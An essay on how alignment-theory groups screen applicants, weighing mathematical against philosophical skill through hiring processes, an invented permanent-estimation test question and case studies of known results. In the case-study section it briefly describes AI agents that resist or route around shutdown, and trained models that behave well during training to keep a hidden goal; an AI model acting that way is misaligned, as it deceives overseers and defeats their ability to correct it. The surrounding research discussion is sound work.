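Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, suggested in 2026 that alignment is more of a philosophical and conceptual problem than a mathematical one. He was extending MIRI's old message, which another forum member had recalled, that alignment might look like a programming problem but was more of a mathematical one. He sees the central task as understanding what a mind is, partly through mathematics and partly through introspection. He thinks this takes people who can leave a hard question open for years while still making progress, and he doubts that anyone can simply direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. If he is right, a candidate could pass every mathematical test and still be unsuited to the most important work.

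However, his own examples of this patience are two mathematicians, Alexander Grothendieck and Peter Scholze, both known for rebuilding the foundations of their subjects. So the remark is an argument against treating alignment as a set of theorems to prove, but a much weaker argument against hiring mathematicians. It does not show whether philosophers would do any better.

Even mathematicians who begin with the right problem may drift towards questions that are tractable but irrelevant, because they need problems on which they can prove something, and the most important questions in alignment may not yet allow proofs. Yudkowsky makes a broader version of this complaint in the MIRI essay, where he writes that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems "on which they can appear to succeed".

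Some problems in agent foundations give mathematicians good professional reasons to move to a special case with more structure, which may no longer resemble the original problem. For example, an agent choosing between actions may need to ask what would happen if its program returned an output other than the one it will in fact return. If the program is deterministic, this means asking what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. Researchers call such suppositions "counterlogicals". Nothing in ordinary mathematics corresponds to them, so there are no established facts from which to begin a proof. Someone first has to decide what properties a good account of counterlogicals should have, which is philosophical work. Other problems concern what arbitrary programs will do. These are precise, but computability theory shows that no general method can solve many of them.

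Mathematicians also normally make progress through special cases, and some of these remain relevant. Kosoy suggests studying only policies that need limited memory, which makes the calculation easier but also fits real agents, whose memory is limited. People who work in words face the opposite danger. They can spend years on an important question without finding out that they have got nowhere, because nothing forces them to be precise. Neither danger is a good reason to exclude a whole group of applicants, because a supervisor can reduce the first by regularly asking how a result applies to real systems, and the second by regularly asking for definitions.

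### The debate on recruiting Terence Tao

In 2022, contributors to LessWrong and related forums discussed whether alignment research should try to recruit Terence Tao. "Tao" was often shorthand for any mathematician of his rank. One proposal was to offer such people about $5 million for a year's work. A user who signs as P. drafted an email to Tao and invited others to argue against sending it. P. suspected that most such mathematicians had either never heard of alignment or dismissed it. P. thought their genius would carry over to alignment once they took it seriously.

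Much of the discussion was about whether Tao would come. Yudkowsky had written that MIRI would "absolutely pay him if he showed up" wanting to work on the problem, but his advisers all claimed that money can't get people at that level to work on problems that don't interest them. A commenter on P.'s post offered counterexamples. Abhinav Kumar, who had helped to work out how densely spheres can be packed in 24 dimensions, left MIT for a hedge fund, and Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists. The commenter admitted that money might not have been the motive in any particular case.

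The same commenter suggested approaching Scott Aaronson first. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had already said he might be willing to spend a year on alignment, and he soon announced he would do so at OpenAI. His case fits what the advisers said, since he was interested before anyone hired him.

Those who thought Tao would be good at the work pointed to his range, including image processing and a mathematical analysis of how boats can sail faster than the wind. Both involve building a simple model of a messy phenomenon, which is close to what conceptual researchers do. Sceptics replied that the people with the most valuable ideas about alignment tended to have a long-standing curiosity about philosophy, and that someone who had spent a whole career on pure mathematics might find it hard to change. Yet some sceptics agreed that a brilliant mathematician had a much better chance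 than a typical person, so the dispute was over how strongly mathematical ability and ability in alignment research go together.

If alignment had plenty of well-posed problems, the natural way to interest a mathematician would be to send him one. P.'s draft contained none. It stressed the importance of the subject and recommended an introductory course, and a commenter objected that Tao should be given technical arguments instead. Kosoy did have a list of mathematical problems in 2022, but the list's absence from the draft suggests that people did not think of the field as a whole as a source of well-posed problems.

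The sceptics had difficulty explaining how anyone would know that Tao was unsuitable. One of them thought that alignment researchers could tell after a trial period whether a newcomer's early ideas showed promise. A supporter found it laughable that a field with no successes might decide that Tao was not good enough. Yudkowsky faces a similar difficulty, because he writes in the MIRI essay that the field can't recognise real progress. Insiders who can recognise conceptual talent can select for it directly, through trials and written work, and have less need to use mathematics as a proxy. If they can't recognise it, they have little basis for claiming that mathematicians lack it.

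In any case, someone could believe that Tao would be the best possible recruit and still reject a mathematical requirement for everybody else.

In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist at the University of Toronto, announced that he would join OpenAI's safety work, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared this to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi "as project manager". In September Tsimerman instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that the institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields, has an initial $10 million from the funder Coefficient Giving, and begins its first research semester in January.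 Its aim is to develop reusable methods for quantifying the risks of AI, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*.

Tsimerman had been worried about AI for some time. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on how AI could kill most or all of humanity, and he told a newspaper that he considered AI safety the most important question of our time. He is therefore close to the exception that Yudkowsky allowed, though at 38 he is no longer in his twenties. His move shows that a top mathematician can take up the subject out of concern, but it is much weaker evidence about people who would come mainly for a large salary. The institute has not yet had time to produce results to judge it by.

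His plans do show where a mathematician's skills might not be enough. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports his complaint that developers currently ask a model to be nice, check whether it is, and more or less stop there if it stays nice for long enough. He would prefer controlled procedures in which a model can't carry out certain operations until some other condition holds, though he admits this is much easier said than done. Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026) adds that he wants to know how to prove mathematically that AI systems are not secretly plotting.

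A mathematician is well placed to find such a proof once someone has defined "plotting". The definition has to cover a system that hides its intentions in ways nobody has anticipated, but not one that merely plans ahead. Someone also has to decide which operations to block and on what condition. Tsimerman may be good at this work too. He is known largely for connecting distant subjects, as when he used an idea from mathematical logic to make progress in algebraic geometry. But other mathematicians had already made both of those subjects precise.

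### Philosophical skill times mathematical skill

Demski says that an applicant's fit for his MATS stream is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. A strong philosopher with almost no mathematics could be an acceptable fit but would have trouble with proofs. A strong mathematician with no philosophy could also be acceptable but might not see which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting.

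A hypothetical example shows the consequences if he is right. Three people apply for a job, each with scores out of ten for mathematics and philosophy, and the employer rejects anyone who scores below 6 in mathematics.

| Applicant | Mathematics | Philosophy | Product | Sum | Passes the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 18 | 11 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 | No |
| C | 2 | 9 | 18 | 11 | No |

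The employer's cut-off selects A whether fit depends on the product or the sum of the two skill scores. If it depends on the product, B is the best applicant. If it depends on the sum, B is the worst and A is one of the two best. Whether the cut-off is a mistake depends on whether a great deal of one skill can make up for a lack of the other. It can when the scores are added, but when they are multiplied, a weakness in either skill reduces the value of the other.

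Multiplying the scores also changes what each person should learn next. One more point in mathematics would raise C's product by 9 but A's by only 2, whereas one more point in philosophy would raise A's by 9. A very strong mathematician would therefore gain more from studying philosophy than from studying more mathematics.

Demski calls his rule rough, and it doesn't quite fit his own caveats. Someone with no philosophical skill would score zero, however good their mathematics, yet he says such a person could be acceptable. One fix is to add the same number of points, k, to every score before multiplying. A then has (9 + k)(2 + k) = 18 + 11k + k², and B has (5 + k)² = 25 + 10k + k². A overtakes B only if k is greater than 7, which is more than B's original score of 5 in each subject, so a modest fix leaves B ahead.

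The ranking is more sensitive to the importance of each skill. Let M be the mathematics score, P the philosophy score and w the weight on mathematics, between 0 and 1, and suppose that fit is proportional to

M^w × P^(1−w)

When w is one half, both skills matter equally and the ranking is the same as for the simple product. A overtakes B when w is greater than about 0.61. An agenda with a long list of well-posed problems, such as Kosoy's, may well have a weight that high, while one that is still looking for the right definitions may not. Kosoy and Demski could therefore both be right about whom they need.

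A and C might also work together. If each did only what they are better at, the pair would have a product of 9 × 9 = 81, compared with a total of 50 for two people like B working separately. The pair would stay ahead as long as misunderstandings reduced the 81 by less than about 38 per cent. They might reduce it by more, because A, with a philosophy score of 2, may not see why C's question matters, and C, with a mathematics score of 2, may not be able to tell whether A has answered it. But an employer with a mathematics cut-off of 6 will turn C away, so it cannot find out whether the pair would do better.

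The example counts against the cut-off only because A is so weak in philosophy. Suppose most people who are strong in mathematics are also fairly good at finding and stating the right problem, or can become so within a few months. Anyone who scores at least 6 in mathematics and 5 in philosophy has a product of at least 30, which is higher than B's. An employer with enough applicants like that would lose little by rejecting B. But if people like A are common, the same cut-off fills the group with researchers who can prove theorems but don't know which ones to prove.

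P. and Yudkowsky disagree about how closely skill in choosing problems is tied to skill in mathematics. P. assumed that a great mathematician's ability would carry over to choosing problems, and Yudkowsky thinks it usually would not. Demski's rule is compatible with either view, because it ranks people whose scores on both skills are already known and does not predict one score from the other.

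## How proof-based work tests screen candidates

An employer applying Demski's rule would have to know how good each applicant is at both mathematics and philosophy. Proof-based work tests, which ask applicants to solve mathematical problems and justify their answers, mostly measure mathematical ability. ARC has the best-documented selection process in alignment theory. It had added a written test by 2023, but the questions are not public.

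### ARC's stages

In its first advertisement, in December 2021, ARC planned a series of one- to two-hour interviews, followed by a paid one-day work sample. It preferred a longer trial for applicants who could manage one. In a revised version, ARC described a single two-hour remote interview and then a day at its office.

By June 2023, ARC began its screening with a three-hour take-home test of "math and computer science puzzles", followed by a 30-minute non-technical phone call and a one-day onsite interview. It offered to pay candidates for their time when logistically possible, and aimed to decide within six weeks of receiving an application. In 2025 ARC kept these stages for theoretical applicants while it developed a separate process for people with some machine learning experience. ARC does not mention a test on its 2026 hiring page, so applicants can't tell from the page whether they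 will face one.

ARC has not explained why it moved the written work to the start of the process. One likely reason is that it saves researchers' time, since each interview takes two hours and a page of answers may take minutes to mark. ARC also introduced the test when it had begun to need more people with theoretical training.

In 2023 a reader asked whether the test was meant for people at olympiad level or for anyone who could handle graduate mathematics. ARC replied that the questions varied in difficulty but were generally easier than olympiad problems, and that graduates with a relevant background should find them accessible. It cared about research ability rather than skill at solving self-contained problems under time limits, so it also considered other signals, such as an applicant's research record. ARC admitted that research ability is very hard to assess.

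A good score was therefore not enough to get the job, but ARC did not say what happened to people with poor scores. If it used the test to decide who got a phone call, a score below the cut-off ruled a candidate out, even if ARC considered many other signals for the rest. ARC also called the questions puzzles and did not say how much written justification it wanted, so the test may have been closer to a set of short answers than to proofs.

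The test resembles part of the job. ARC's researchers mostly work independently, with check-ins about twice a week, and ARC typically breaks its research problems into smaller subproblems. Three hours of puzzles is a reasonable imitation of working on one of these subproblems. But the staff also spend a significant part of their time deciding what to work on, and ARC wanted new colleagues to help with this. By 2025, it estimated that a typical researcher spent about a quarter of their time collaborating. A take-home test doesn't measure how well candidates choose problems or collaborate, though the day at the office might.

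Most people who passed every stage came as visiting researchers, and ARC expected to keep at most about half of them. A visit can show that someone who did well on the test doesn't suit the work, but ARC can't tell whom it wrongly rejected because it never sees how they would have done. Even a stay rate of one half is weak evidence about the test, since a visitor may be an excellent mathematician but lack another quality the work needs.

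### Reasoning tests, problem sets and proposals

MATS has no central proof test for theorists. For the round that starts in January 2027, all applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test that covers numerical literacy, probability and spatial reasoning and needs no special preparation. Applicants to the empirical track then take one or two standard assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours. Theory applicants skip this stage and apply directly to streams, where they answer short questions and sometimes write a research proposal. Mentors can then set interviews and work tests.

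According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 687 people selected the theory track for summer 2026, 229 reached the stage at which mentors reviewed applicants, and 36 received offers. If these figures are right, MATS rejected two-thirds of the theory applicants before any mentor could set them a mathematical problem. The analysis is unsigned and hosted outside MATS's website, so the figures should be read with some caution. Applicants could also select several tracks, so some of the 36 offers may have come from streams outside theory.

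Kosoy set problems for applicants to her MATS stream in winter 2023. After applications closed, a reader asked her how she had intended people to approach them. The reader thought they could put together "tedious proofs" for two of the questions without much general insight, and had found no method for a third. They also wondered what knowledge or skill the questions were meant to test. A valid but laborious proof might earn full marks if the marker wants correctness but few if the marker wants insight, so applicants who don't know which is wanted can't decide how to spend their time.

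Other mentors prefer to see how an applicant would choose a project. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant describes receiving a work test from a MATS mentor they hadn't applied to. The task was to write a research proposal.

The main part of Dovetail's application process is a project proposal. Applicants for the 2026 fellowship first have a 20-minute conversation, then an hour-long interview in which they and the organisers come up with possible projects. They then spend roughly six to ten hours reading, thinking and writing a more detailed proposal, for which Dovetail pays them £200. In 2025 Dovetail also held a second hour-long interview to go through the proposal, which would have helped to show whether applicants understood what they had written.

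A proposal lets applicants show that they can find a promising question, but it doesn't require them to prove anything. Applicants also write it early in their study of the subject. Dovetail estimates that people need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the concepts relate to its research problems. An applicant who has already spent months on the forums where the field discusses its work therefore has a large head start over a mathematician who has only just heard of it. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, written after the first round, reports that applicants fell fairly clearly into those who already belonged to that community and those who were applying to anything vaguely related to AI. A proposal would separate these two groups well, but partly by measuring familiarity with the field.

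Iliad selects for mathematical strength but has not announced a test of it. *Announcing*, Iliad's call for applicants to its 2026 programmes, lists only two stages, a common application form and interviews. When someone asked whether a physics degree and some proof-based coursework would be enough, the reply was "Yes sufficient! Claude can fill in the rest", with a smiley. The interviews may include proofs, but their content is not public.

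MATS has tried to test judgement directly, though only for empirical research. During selection for the summer 2026 fellowship, about 394 applicants took a "research taste" test, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, part of the same unsigned MATS analysis, found almost no correlation (0.03) between their results and a composite score for research, technical and soft skills.

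The result suggests that an employer can't rely on a general technical score to identify people with good judgement. It doesn't show that research taste is unrelated to technical ability, because mathematics made up only 7 per cent of the composite score and MATS had already removed people with low composites, which tends to shrink a correlation.

### An invented question about permanents

The following question is invented because ARC's own are not public. Its subject comes from a sample project MATS lists for ARC's stream, which is to estimate quantities such as the permanent of a matrix with methods that compete with sampling.

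The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row, with no two entries in the same column. The determinant sums the same products, but with a minus sign on half of them. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

The question has two parts:

(a) Each entry of an n by n matrix is +1 or −1, decided by an independent toss of a fair coin. Find the mean of the permanent and the mean of its square, and prove your answers.

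(b) Propose a way to estimate the permanent of one given matrix of this kind without sampling. Then find a matrix on which your estimate fails badly.

For part (a), write the permanent as

per(A) = Σ a(1, σ(1)) × a(2, σ(2)) × … × a(n, σ(n))

where σ runs over the n! ways of giving each row its own column. Each product multiplies n different entries, which are independent and have mean 0, so the product has mean 0. The mean of the permanent is therefore 0.

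Squaring the permanent gives a sum over pairs of choices, σ and τ. When σ and τ are the same, every entry in the combined product appears twice, so the product is 1. There are n! such pairs, so together they contribute n!. When σ and τ differ, they have different columns in at least one row, and σ's entry in that row appears only once in the product. That entry has mean 0 and is independent of the other entries in the product, so the whole product has mean 0. The mean of the square is therefore n!, which is 2 for n = 2 and 6 for n = 3.

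For n = 2, the products ad and bc are each +1 or −1, so the permanent is 2, 0, 0 or −2 with equal probability, and its square averages 2.

An applicant may get the right answer by wrongly claiming that the n! products are independent, so their variances add up to n!. A test that checks only final answers would miss this mistake. For n = 3, there are six products, and each entry of the matrix appears in exactly two of them. Multiplying all six together therefore always gives 1, so any five determine the sixth and the products are not independent. Their variances still add up because any two of the products are uncorrelated, as the argument about pairs establishes.

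Part (b) rules out sampling, which here would mean choosing columns at random, averaging the resulting products and multiplying by n!. The permanent of a random 10 by 10 matrix is typically about the square root of 10! in size, or 1,900. Reducing the sampling error to that size takes about 3.6 million random products, as many as the permanent has terms.

The laziest estimate is always to answer 0, the mean. The matrix whose entries are all +1 defeats it, because its permanent is n!.

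A better estimate uses the row sums. If r₁, …, rₙ are the sums of the rows, estimate the permanent as

n! × (r₁/n) × (r₂/n) × … × (rₙ/n)

This estimate treats each row's choice of column as independent of the others. It is exact when every entry is +1. But for the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), both row sums are 0, so the estimate is 0, while the permanent is −2, as far from 0 as a 2 by 2 matrix of signs allows. For every even n, an n by n matrix with identical rows, half of whose entries are −1, also has an estimate of 0 and a permanent as far from 0 as possible.

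The applicant might reply that these examples have informative column sums, and propose calculating one estimate from the rows and another from the columns, then keeping whichever is further from 0. This rule also fails for the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because all its row and column sums are 0 but its permanent is 2.

A cleverer repair uses the fact that flipping every sign in a row or column changes only the sign of the permanent. It flips rows and columns until the first row and column contain only +1, applies the row-sum estimate, and then corrects the sign of the answer. This gives the right result for both 2 by 2 examples.

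The repair makes the estimate worse for the 4 by 4 matrix whose first row is (1, 1, 1, −1) and whose other entries are all +1. The matrix's permanent is 2 × 3! = 12, and the original row-sum estimate is also 12. The repaired method changes the signs in the last column, so the row sums become 4, 2, 2 and 2. It then calculates 24 × 1 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 3 and corrects the sign to give −3.

An applicant who takes both sides like this plays a small version of ARC's builder-breaker game. ARC explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that it can use this method, with pen and paper, to rule out nearly all the algorithms it thinks of. MATS's list of projects for ARC's stream also includes counterexamples to proposed algorithms.

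The best applicants might ask how much the row-sum estimate improves on always answering 0 for a random matrix. Multiplying out the row sums gives nⁿ products, one for each way of taking an entry from every row, and only n! of these belong to the permanent. The other products are uncorrelated with the permanent, so they add noise. The mean squared error is n! for the answer 0 and

n! × (1 − n!/nⁿ)

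for the row-sum estimate. That is an improvement of half when n = 2, but of only about 0.04 per cent when n = 10. The estimate is excellent for some unusual matrices and almost worthless for typical ones. Whether that makes it a good estimate depends on what someone wants it for, which the question deliberately leaves open.

### Marking proof and judgement separately

A marking scheme out of 20 might look like this.

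| Task | Marks | Needed for full marks | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the permanent | 2 | Independence within each product | Proof |
| Mean of the square | 6 | Counting the identical pairs (2) and showing why every other pair averages to 0 (4) | Proof |
| Estimate | 3 | A rule that anyone could apply, with a reason to expect it to work | Judgement |
| Defeating matrix | 4 | A checked example (2) and a pattern that works for many sizes (2) | Both |
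| Diagnosis | 5 | The assumption that failed, whether the failure matters, and what to try next | Judgement |

The marks for finding a matrix that defeats the estimate need a condition. Otherwise an applicant could give 0 as the estimate, defeat it with the matrix of all +1s and collect all 4 marks, while someone with a much better estimate struggled to find its weakness. The marker could award these marks only when the estimate depends on the matrix's entries.

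Suppose one applicant earns all 8 marks for proof but only 3 of the other 12. Another uses the false independence argument and earns 5 marks for proof, but earns 10 for the open part. The second applicant has the higher total, 15 against 11. An employer who set only part (a) and required 6 marks would hire the first applicant and reject the second without learning how well they handle open questions. That test would suit a research agenda with well-posed problems better than one still looking for definitions.

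Two mathematicians would seldom differ by more than a mark on part (a), but they might disagree a good deal about whether a diagnosis is insightful, especially if one of them already favours a particular approach to the problem. An employer can reduce this risk by having two people mark the open part separately, or by asking the applicant to defend the estimate in conversation. Both take staff time, which helps explain why closed puzzles are attractive early in the hiring process.

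Part (a) also can't show whether an applicant would have asked a good question on their own. Both of its answers are the same for the determinant, because the minus signs disappear when the products are squared. But computers can calculate large determinants quickly, while nobody knows a fast general method for exact permanents. An applicant who noticed this might ask what other property of a matrix makes its permanent hard to estimate. That question could be the most useful sentence in the answer, but a scheme that marks only proofs would give it no credit.

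### Time, money and the order of the stages

A time limit favours people who have recently taken examinations or trained for contests. It tends to exclude slow, careful thinkers, people working in a second language, and people who left university years ago and need an hour to remember how to handle permutations. Without a limit, applicants with more free time have the advantage. Dovetail suggests six to ten hours for its proposal, but it can't stop someone from spending thirty, and a parent with a full-time job may struggle to find six. Longer unsupervised tests also make it easier to use outside help, including AI systems.

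Difficulty matters as much as time. The applicant who described the MATS proposal task reports that the average score on the coding test was 540 out of 600, and that most people with full marks still didn't get in. A test on which most people do well can screen out weak applicants but can't rank strong ones. ARC's questions are easier than olympiad problems, which suggests that ARC also uses them to check for a minimum standard and leaves finer distinctions to the onsite day and the visit.

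Closed problems, which have a definite answer, tend to exclude able people who happen to have taken the wrong courses. Anyone who has studied probabilistic combinatorics knows the method of expanding a square into pairs and could finish part (a) in ten minutes, while someone equally able might need an hour to invent it. People whose main strength is finding the right question also get no credit for it on closed problems. Open problems tend to exclude people who have never seen research done up close, such as undergraduates without a supervisor. They may not know that a failed estimate is a good answer if they explain clearly why it failed, and may hide the failure. Giving applicants the marking scheme in advance would remove much of this disadvantage and take almost no effort.

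The order of the stages decides who gets to take the test. When the test comes late, the employer has usually already rejected some applicants based on their forms, and people with unusual backgrounds may be among them. An early test gives these people a chance to show their ability, but it takes far more of applicants' time overall. If 100 people each spend three hours on a test for one post, the 99 who don't get it will have spent 297 hours in total.

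Paying applicants to take the test makes it fairer to people who can't afford to lose a day's wages. Dovetail's £200 works out at £20 to £33 an hour, close to the £30 an hour that it pays its fellows in 2026. But a small group can afford to pay only a few applicants, so the test has to come later in the process, after the group has chosen them by some other means. At Dovetail's rate, 100 proposals would cost £20,000, more than the roughly £12,000 that a full-time fellow earns in ten weeks.

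The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which works on policy, combines the two approaches. According to its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, selected candidates first take an automated 20-minute (approximately) test of abstract reasoning. Those who pass take a paid remote work test, followed by interviews and reference checks.

The later stages exclude people for reasons that have little to do with ability. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant recalls invitations to interview with twelve mentors, which would be hard to fit around an ordinary job. Candidates who live outside Berkeley must travel there for ARC's onsite day. ARC's visiting posts are paid and flexible in length, but many people can't leave a job or a family for ten weeks when the chance of a permanent place may be no better than one in two.

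A theory group could reduce some of these problems by splitting the permanent question. It could give every applicant part (a) as a short unpaid exercise, and an equally short one on finding the flaw in an argument written in words. Anyone who did well on either would receive part (b) as paid work. The group would have more answers to mark and more people to pay, but a strong conceptual thinker who is out of practice at algebra could still reach the open part.

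## Who has done the work: careers, open prizes and fellowships

A test removes applicants before they have done any alignment research, so it helps to look at people who have done some. A single exception would refute the claim that nobody contributes without research-level mathematics. Even a long list of authors with mathematics doctorates wouldn't prove the claim, partly because employers chose many of them for their mathematics.

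### Six results and their authors

In the 2015 paper "Corrigibility", Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong tried to design an agent that lets its operators shut it down. One proposal adjusts the agent's rewards so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. The agent then gains nothing by stopping people from pressing it. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working, and it may build helper systems that ignore the button. The mathematics is short, consisting of a formula for the adjustment and a few proofs about the agent's behaviour. Armstrong had a doctorate in mathematics, while Yudkowsky had not attended high school or university.

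Yudkowsky's case shows that a degree isn't necessary. It is much weaker evidence that mathematical knowledge isn't necessary, because he had taught himself a good deal of logic and probability and was writing with three other people.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor published in 2016, took far more mathematics. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The method uses an imaginary market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. It sets the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Many properties of sensible belief follow from this condition. For example, the price of a share in "this distant digit of pi is a 7" settles at about 10 cents, provided no fast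 method predicts the digits better than chance.

"Logical Induction" uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem to show that suitable prices exist at every step. The theorem is one of a family of results that Garrabrant later advised newcomers to learn. Garrabrant had been a doctoral student in mathematics at UCLA, and Critch had a mathematics doctorate from Berkeley. The paper consists mostly of theorems, so the team clearly needed research-level mathematics. It is less clear that every member needed it, since Soares had come from a job as a programmer at Google.

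Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing their theory of infra-Bayesianism in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and assumes that one of them is right, but the real world is too complicated for any hypothesis to describe in full. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a partial hypothesis, such as "every second coin toss lands heads", without assuming anything about the other tosses. It considers all the probability distributions that fit the hypothesis and chooses the action with the best worst-case result. Developing this into a theory of learning requires many new theorems. Kosoy, who took a first degree in mathematics and then worked in the software industry, proved many of them without a doctorate. Her advertisement likewise asks for original theorems and does not require a diploma.

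The mathematics of the power-seeking theorems is sound, but its relevance is disputed. Alexander Turner and four co-authors, including Critch, published the theorems in 2021 in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". As a small example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is given a random value from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal three times out of four. The theorems use symmetries between outcomes to extend this reasoning to much larger environments.

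However, nobody trains an AI system by drawing its goals at random and then computing the best possible policy. Turner came to worry that people were using the paper to predict what trained systems would do, and wrote that he sometimes imagined retracting it. The proofs were unchanged, but he had changed his mind about whether optimal policies were the right thing to study. Referees could check the proofs without settling that conceptual question.

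"Risks from Learned Optimization", from 2019, contains almost no mathematics. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors pointed out that training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, and that this goal might differ from the one used in training. A model that understood its situation might then behave well during training to keep its goal. The paper contributed distinctions and terms that much later research on deception in AI systems has used. Hubinger was an undergraduate in mathematics and computer science when the work began. One co-author, Garrabrant, was a research mathematician, though the argument did not obviously need one.

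ELK falls somewhere in between. Christiano had a doctorate in theoretical computer science, and the counterexamples in the ELK report draw on it. Cotra, his co-author, describes herself as "semi-technical" in the discussion below Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). She had studied computer science as an undergraduate, spent most of her working days writing, and could still solve algorithm problems "slowly and painfully". She spent about 100 hours on the report, mainly making it accessible to more readers by getting her own "dumb questions" answered in the text.

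Hubinger's case contradicts the first claim, that nobody can contribute to alignment without research-level mathematics. Cotra's does too, if making a problem clear to others counts as a contribution. But both had some mathematical training and worked closely with people who had much more, so their cases don't show whether a whole group could do without research-level mathematics.

### Learning the mathematics late, or first

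Turner was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and he learned much of the relevant mathematics after deciding to work on alignment. From 2018 he published reviews of the textbooks he was studying on his own, beginning with an introduction to set theory from MIRI's reading list. Soares had done much the same with MIRI's course list in 2013, while still employed as a programmer. Soares would probably have done much worse on a proof test at the start of that year than at the end, and an employer who tested him only in January would probably have turned away someone who later co-wrote "Corrigibility" and "Logical Induction".

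This doesn't show that most programmers could do the same, because nobody has counted the people who started the same list of textbooks and gave up.

Tsimerman finished his first degree at 18, won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and took his doctorate at Princeton in 2011, according to Globes. He received the Fields Medal for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture, a statement about geometry that is important in number theory, BetaKit reports. By then he had stopped supervising graduate students who weren't working on AI, because he was unsure what future mathematics had, and had moved his own research away from number theory.

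He switched partly because of mathematics. Qubit reports that he waited for years to see whether AI would become as useful as some researchers claimed, then began using it and watched it solve problems he might have worked on himself. He also wants government and international bodies to examine every model before its release, using tests that they keep updating and debate in public. Because this proposal is about institutions, his Fields Medal gives him an audience for it more than any special competence.

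Tsimerman founded the institute with Critch instead of joining OpenAI. Jackson reports that it will still work with OpenAI and other laboratories, and that it is looking for more funders. Critch had already made the same change of subject and has well-known alignment results. Working with him may be a good way for a great mathematician to enter the field, since he can presumably tell Tsimerman which questions other people have tried. For now, Tsimerman's career is evidence about recruitment, and it can't show whether mathematicians of his ability produce better alignment research.

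### Who is missing from the careers

All these people were able to stay in the field long enough to finish something, and there is no public record of what the people MIRI or ARC turned away might have done. There is also no independent measure of success. The six results are well known because other alignment researchers, many of them mathematically trained, discuss and build on them. A list of famous results will include too many theorems and mathematicians if these researchers overvalue theorems, and too few if they are impressed by memorable names for vague worries.

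Prizes have the same weakness, but they leave some record of how many people tried. Mowshowitz and Slepnev, in *Announcement*, give the results of the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize, which Christiano funded and which took entries in the second half of 2018. Four of the ten entries won, sharing $20,000. Turner received one of the two first prizes for a way of penalising an agent's side effects. The other went to Demski and Garrabrant for "Embedded Agency", a series of mostly informal essays on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Wei Dai received one of the second prizes for two essays on neglected problems, written in ordinary prose. So the judges rewarded conceptual work, though Demski and Garrabrant are hardly representative of people without mathematics.

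Free time may have mattered as much as training. One reader noted that, as far as they could see, none of the prize's first 16 awards had gone to someone with a full-time occupation outside alignment. The reader had not entered because they expected a winning entry to take about a month. Interest had also fallen sharply since the first round, and another reader suggested that newcomers had given up after seeing the polished winning entries.

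### The ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to avoid this problem by setting a smaller task. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy for training a model to report what it knows. Proposals had to withstand all of ARC's existing counterexamples, but they didn't have to be full solutions.

An obvious proposal, penalising the reporter for the amount of computation it uses, shows how hard that was. The human simulator has to work out everything a person would conclude, whereas the direct translator only has to look up the answer, so the penalty might favour honesty. But ARC's list already contained a counterexample, a possible case in which the predictor's model of the world is so large, and each human concept depends on so much of it, that translating takes far longer than imitating a person. The penalty would then favour the simulator.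 To win, an entrant would have to either repair the proposal, perhaps by finding questions that force the simulator to do very hard reasoning, or explain why that situation can't occur.

An entrant needs some feeling for computation and probability to play this game, and must be able to tell a real repair from a restatement, but doesn't need to prove a theorem. ARC invited questions "no matter how 'dumb'" and wrote that many people could contribute. It also paid four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made before the contest began.

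The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports on 30 proposals from 25 people. ARC awarded $70,000 to eight people by its own count, although its list contains only seven different names. Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard, won the largest prize, $20,000. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel, already had a doctorate in mathematics and later joined ARC. So even though the contest had no entry requirements, much of its first-round money went to people who would have passed a mathematical screen.

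ARC would have given another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. He was a grant-maker who, by his own account, had "next to no formal technical education". He had read an online guide to neural networks but had never worked through a textbook on them or written his own code for them. He thought the report required little more than a basic understanding of deep learning and a vague one of Bayes nets, and he sometimes found the appendices with pseudocode easier to follow than the diagrams. He spent 20 to 30 hours on his proposals, some of them while walking.

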